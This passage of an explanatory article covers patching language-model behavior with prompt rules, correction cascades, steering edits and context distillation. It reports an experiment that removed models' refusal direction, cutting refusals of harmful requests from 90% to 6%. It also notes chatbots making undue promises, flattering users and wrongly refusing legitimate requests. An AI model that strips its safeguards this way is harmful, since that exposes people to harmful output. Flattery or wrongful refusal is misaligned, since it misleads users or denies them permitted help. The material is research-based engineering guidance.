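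The shop could use the same approach if it planned to let its chatbot issue refunds directly. Last month's rate of undue promises with the patch, say 1%, may be an excellent forecast for next month, but it doesn't reflect the new power. Suppose the rate in test conversations is 4% without the power and 7% with it. The test customers are clearly more difficult than real ones, but the 3-point difference may still be informative. Adding it to last month's 1% gives a forecast of about 4%. This extends Hendry and Mizon's idea to a case they did not study. It assumes that the new power adds as many points with real customers as in the tests, so the shop should try the power on a small group of customers first.

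### Two patches compared

The line in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt about who was president passes most of these checks. The diagnosis was specific, since it identified a fact that had changed after training. The model would have repeated the error to anyone who asked, unless told otherwise. If the diagnosis was right, a model with newer training data would not need the line, and Opus 4.7 did not. Developers could still test the model without the patch through Anthropic's API. The line's weakness is that it corrects only one fact. A model that lacks the news of a new president probably also lacks the names of the new cabinet.

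Google's block on gorilla labels does much worse. The image model mistook people for animals, and the block treats this as a problem with particular words. Google seems to have blocked more words over the years, much like adding to the list of exceptions to Lakatos's law. The block may still be worth keeping, but the absence of new "gorilla" labels is no evidence that the model has improved.

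## What happens when patches pile up or the model beneath them changes?

A patch corrects the behavior of one model. If the developer later improves or replaces that model, the patch may become useless or start causing errors. Developers can prevent this by retesting old patches whenever the model changes, but they often don't know why a patch is there.

### Corrections that depend on an error

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe a trap they call a correction cascade. Engineers have a model for one problem and need answers to a slightly different one, so they train a small second model to correct the first model's output. This is quick, but the correction depends on the first model's errors. Other engineers may then build further corrections on top of it.

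Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 too low on average, and the forecaster adds a fixed 2 to each. Another team then finds the fault in the model and repairs it. The model is now right on average, but the system still adds 2, so its forecasts are 2 too high. With noise of variance s², the mean squared errors are

| | Model alone | Model with 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair (2 too low) | 4 + s² | s² |
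| Half repaired (1 too low) | 1 + s² | 1 + s² |
| Fully repaired | s² | 4 + s² |

Each improvement to the model makes the whole system worse. A team that tested its repair only in the live system would probably reject it. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". To escape the deadlock, the team must repair the model and remove the correction at the same time, so they have to know that the correction exists.

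Recalculating an intercept correction every week is safer than keeping it fixed. If the manager adds the model's latest error each week, the forecast is 2 too high for one week after the repair, and then the correction falls to about zero. A fixed correction stays at 2 until somebody changes it, and a sentence in a system prompt also remains until somebody changes it.

Sculley and colleagues suggest either giving the original model extra inputs so that it can learn the corrections itself, or building a separate model for the second problem.

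### Old rules on new models

An error like the extra 2 can also occur in language models. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 tends to write more concisely than GPT-5.5, so an old instruction such as "Be concise" can make its answers too short. Suppose the coffee-machine shop's old chatbot wrote 200 words per reply, and a brevity rule cut this to 120. If a new model writes 130 words by default and the rule again removes 80, its instructions for descaling a machine will be only 50 words long.

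The replies could also shrink because the new model follows instructions more closely. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models, so rules that developers wrote in capital letters to make older models use tools can make these two use them too often. The shop can tell the two causes apart by running the new model without the rule. If the replies are about 130 words long, the shop should drop the rule, and if they are still 200, it should soften the rule's wording.

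Anthropic and OpenAI now advise developers to prune old prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* adds that unclear or conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra stop work early. The guides give few figures, but independent researchers have measured how a fixed prompt's results change when the model does.

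Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, 2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. With a second prompt, which split the grading into separate questions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%, so the harm came from the combination of prompt and model.

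An average can also hide many new mistakes. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of judgments went from right to wrong in that upgrade under the first prompt, compared with 2.3% for a minor update of Google's Gemini Flash. (They describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgments. Their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgments, in which case the upgrade lost nearly half of the correct ones.)

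Developers can't easily predict which cases a model update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, across six benchmarks. The best sign differed between multiple-choice questions, harder mathematics and code, so there is no good substitute for rerunning the old tests.

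### Rules without a recorded reason

Companies also add rules faster than they explain them. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a February 2026 article from the software company nilenso, quotes odd instructions from coding assistants' system prompts, taken from public code or leaks. Its explanations of the faults behind these instructions are the author's untested guesses.

| Rule in the prompt | Conjectured reason |
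|---|---|
| Codex must use a tool called "apply_patch" and never "applypatch" or "apply-patch" | OpenAI trained the model with older names for the tool |
| Cursor's own model must not identify itself as GPT, Claude or another well-known model | Models often pick up such names from their training data |
| Cursor must write detailed code even if the user wants concise conversation | The model also shortens its code when someone asks for brief replies |
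| Claude Code must avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right" | The model flatters users |

If the third guess is right, that rule patches the side effect of another instruction, like a second correction in a cascade. The fourth rule did not stop the flattery, according to nilenso, and seems to have disappeared when Opus 4.6 was released. The author credits better training, but that is also a guess.

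Many leftover rules may do nothing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and tested models with and without each one in the prompt. Without being told to, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic had told Claude to write almost no comments in code, because older models' comments were often wrong. It now tells Claude to match the surrounding code.

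A rule that the current model doesn't need may still be useful after the model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A developer who deletes a redundant rule should therefore keep testing the behavior.

Faults can also come back. Anthropic dropped its instruction against words such as "genuinely" and "honestly" with Opus 4.7. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) found a similar line in Fable 5.1's prompt but not in Fable 5's. Breunig guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that somebody reported it too late.

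### When training continues under a steering edit

Developers can write some kinds of steering into a model's weights. Strictly speaking, the result is no longer a patch, though the edit itself needs no training. Let d be a direction of length 1 that stands for a behavior, and W a matrix of weights whose output the network adds to its activations. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, this removes all of W's output along d. A smaller a weakens the behavior, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it.

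In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits survive further training. They removed the direction for refusing requests from five models of 3 to 14 billion weights, and strengthened the direction for brief answers in separate copies. They then trained some edited models on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). The table gives averages for the five models.

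| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 108 |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 69 |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, averaged over the models, and reinforcement learning removed 2%. Glass and colleagues warn against using these results to compare the two methods, because the training data and settings also differed. Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, but that seems to have been enough to bring refusals back. Few of the examples worked against brevity, and three of the five models kept all of the edit's effect on brevity. The other two lost most or all of it.

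The edit itself hardly changed, with training restoring on average only 0.4% of what it had altered along d, even in models that had started refusing again. These models apparently produced refusals in other ways, which the researchers did not trace. An engineer who only checked that the edit was still in the weights would have wrongly concluded that it still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behavior again after any further training. They prefer steering while the model runs where possible, because engineers can then compute a new vector for the retrained model.

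### How to retire a patch

Retiring a patch is easier if its author records why it exists. The record should include the fault, some conversations that show it, the model version, and what would make the patch unnecessary. A new return period would make the shop's rule about returns unnecessary. A rule against giving way to insistent customers would become unnecessary if a new model no longer gave way, so the shop should review that rule whenever its provider changes the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on one model version where the provider allows it, so that the developer controls when the model changes, and running the full set of tests after even a minor update.

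At the review, the shop removes the rule from a random sample of conversations and compares them with the rest. The sample may have to be large. Suppose 1% of conversations contain an undue promise with the rule in place, and the shop would keep the rule if removing it raised this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, it needs about 2,300 conversations in each group. For a dangerous fault, such as bad safety advice, the staff should instead rerun stored conversations without the rule. Even if 500 reruns produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%.

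The comparison also has to cover more than the original fault. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of tests had found no problem. When users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the new line had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after releasing it. The company now plans to restrict such rules to the model they are meant for, test each prompt change more broadly, and release risky changes gradually.

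When two rules prevent the same fault, each looks unnecessary if the shop removes it alone, but removing both brings the fault back. The shop should therefore drop one rule and leave it out while testing whether the other is needed.

If the fault does not return and nothing else gets worse, the shop can drop the rule and keep its test conversations for the next model. If the fault returns, the shop keeps the rule and sets a new review date.

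### Training the rule into the model

If a rule works well and will be needed for a long time, a developer can move it into the weights through *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed this method partly because a prompt takes up context space and computation in every conversation. Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt would instead teach it to produce text like the prompt.

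The method uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that receives the rule and a "student" that does not. They can start with identical weights, as in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). In the version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes a reply, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each next token of that reply. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

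D = sum over possible tokens of p × log(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose the reply so far is "You can return it within". The student gives "30" a probability of 90% and "14" a probability of 10%, while the teacher, which has the new rule, gives them 5% and 95%. D is then 2.38. If training moves the student to 10% and 90%, D falls to 0.02.

Ye and colleagues tried this with system prompts for medical questions and for recognising hateful or otherwise unsafe text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

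| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones every time, perhaps because training also gave them practice at the task. In related experiments that distilled lessons from solved problems, scores on a general instruction-following test fell by less than one percentage point.

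Distillation repairs a fault when the prompted model behaves correctly and the right behavior is unlikely to change. A rule against giving in to insistent customers could be distilled if it works for warranties and safety as well as refunds. After distilling the rule, the developer has to delete it from the prompt, or the model may get the same correction twice, like the repaired forecast that still had 2 added to it.

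The return period is a poor candidate for distillation, because the shop may change it again next year and would then need a new patch that contradicts the weights. Distilling a rule with side effects is worse, because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. For example, distilling the reminder that made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away legitimate requests would train those wrongful refusals into the model, and deleting the reminder would no longer remove them.
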